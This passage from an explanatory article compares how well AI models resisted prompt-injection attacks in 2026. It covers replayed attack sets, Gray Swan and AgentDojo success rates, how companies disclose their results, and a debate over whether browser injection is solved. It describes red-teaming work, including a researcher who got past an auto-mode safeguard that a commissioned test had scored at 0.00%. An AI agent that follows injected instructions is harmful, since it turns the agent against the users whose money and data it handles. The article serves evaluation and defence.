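Despite these problems, models have clearly become harder to fool. The best evidence comes from running the same attacks against old and new models. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their collection of attacks, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro. The scores of OpenAI's Sol and Astra show a similar improvement.

Anthropic's models improved quickly in 2026. On the 28-scenario version of the Gray Swan benchmark, The Decoder reports attack success rates at 15 attempts of 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 2.8% for Fable 5 and 2.0% for Opus 5, all released between May and July. On the larger version, the later Fable 5.1 had a rate almost four fifths lower than Opus 5's.

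Some of this progress may come from models learning particular attacks. Gray Swan gives each company the attacks that people used on its models, so the company can train against them, and later competitions are likely to include some attacks based on similar ideas. Newer scenarios reduce this advantage but don't remove it.

General ability doesn't explain the gains well. In the competition, a model's score on difficult science questions was only weakly related to its resistance, and the relationship could have been due to chance. In the browser test without safeguards, Sonnet 5 was the most robust of the four Claude models, at 0.28%, although Fable 5.1 is more capable. Dziemian and colleagues think the model family and how a company trains it matter more. Developers can't assume that a more capable model will make an agent safer.

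### What companies publish

A comparison by VentureBeat in mid-2026 found large differences in what companies disclosed. Anthropic published injection test results for Opus 4.8 in four settings (software tools, coding, computer use and browsing), including results for repeated attempts in some of them. OpenAI published one score for GPT-5.5, from an internal test with known attacks. Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Meta, which released open models rather than a finished assistant, reported results on AgentDojo's 97 tasks.

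OpenAI has since published more. In August, it added prompt injection results to its GPT-5.6 report, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) described. For Astra, it included the Gray Swan results for repeated attempts and dropped two older tests because recent models scored nearly perfectly on them.

However, OpenAI combines coding, software tools and computer use in one average. Fable 5.1 averaged 1.0% overall but 4.1% in graphical computer use, so Astra's average of 8.5% gives little indication of how it would do in a browser. The average from OpenAI's internal test has the same limitation.

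Anthropic's reports are the most useful for choosing a browser agent because they report each setting separately and count both attempts and scenarios. They are also the easiest to quote selectively. A salesperson could truthfully cite 0% for Fable 5.1 and a critic 56.87%, both from the same chapter.

### Is browser injection nearly solved?

The Decoder suggested in July that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in the browser, after attacks failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. The September results fit that view. Auto mode stopped every attack on Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and the only attack that succeeded was against the older Fable 5, after a fallback to Opus 4.8. The attackers were professionals, who are likely to be more skilled than the people behind most of the crude injections on public websites.

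A sceptic would say the defence had a large advantage, because nobody revised the attacks after they failed against Fable 5.1 or auto mode. Anthropic itself warns that fixed sets of known attacks can create "a false sense of security". Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, gives an example from coding. A commissioned test of auto mode found an attack success rate of 0.00%, but a researcher then succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

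The optimists are probably right about attacks that already exist. A user with a current model and its full safeguards is unlikely to lose money to an injection written for last year's agents. The sceptics have the better evidence about attackers who study one product and keep revising their text, although most of that evidence comes from coding, where fallback is far more common than in the browser. Testing auto mode against an attacker as strong as the one in the latest coding test, but trained on browser tasks, would do more to settle the question than running many more attempts with old attacks.
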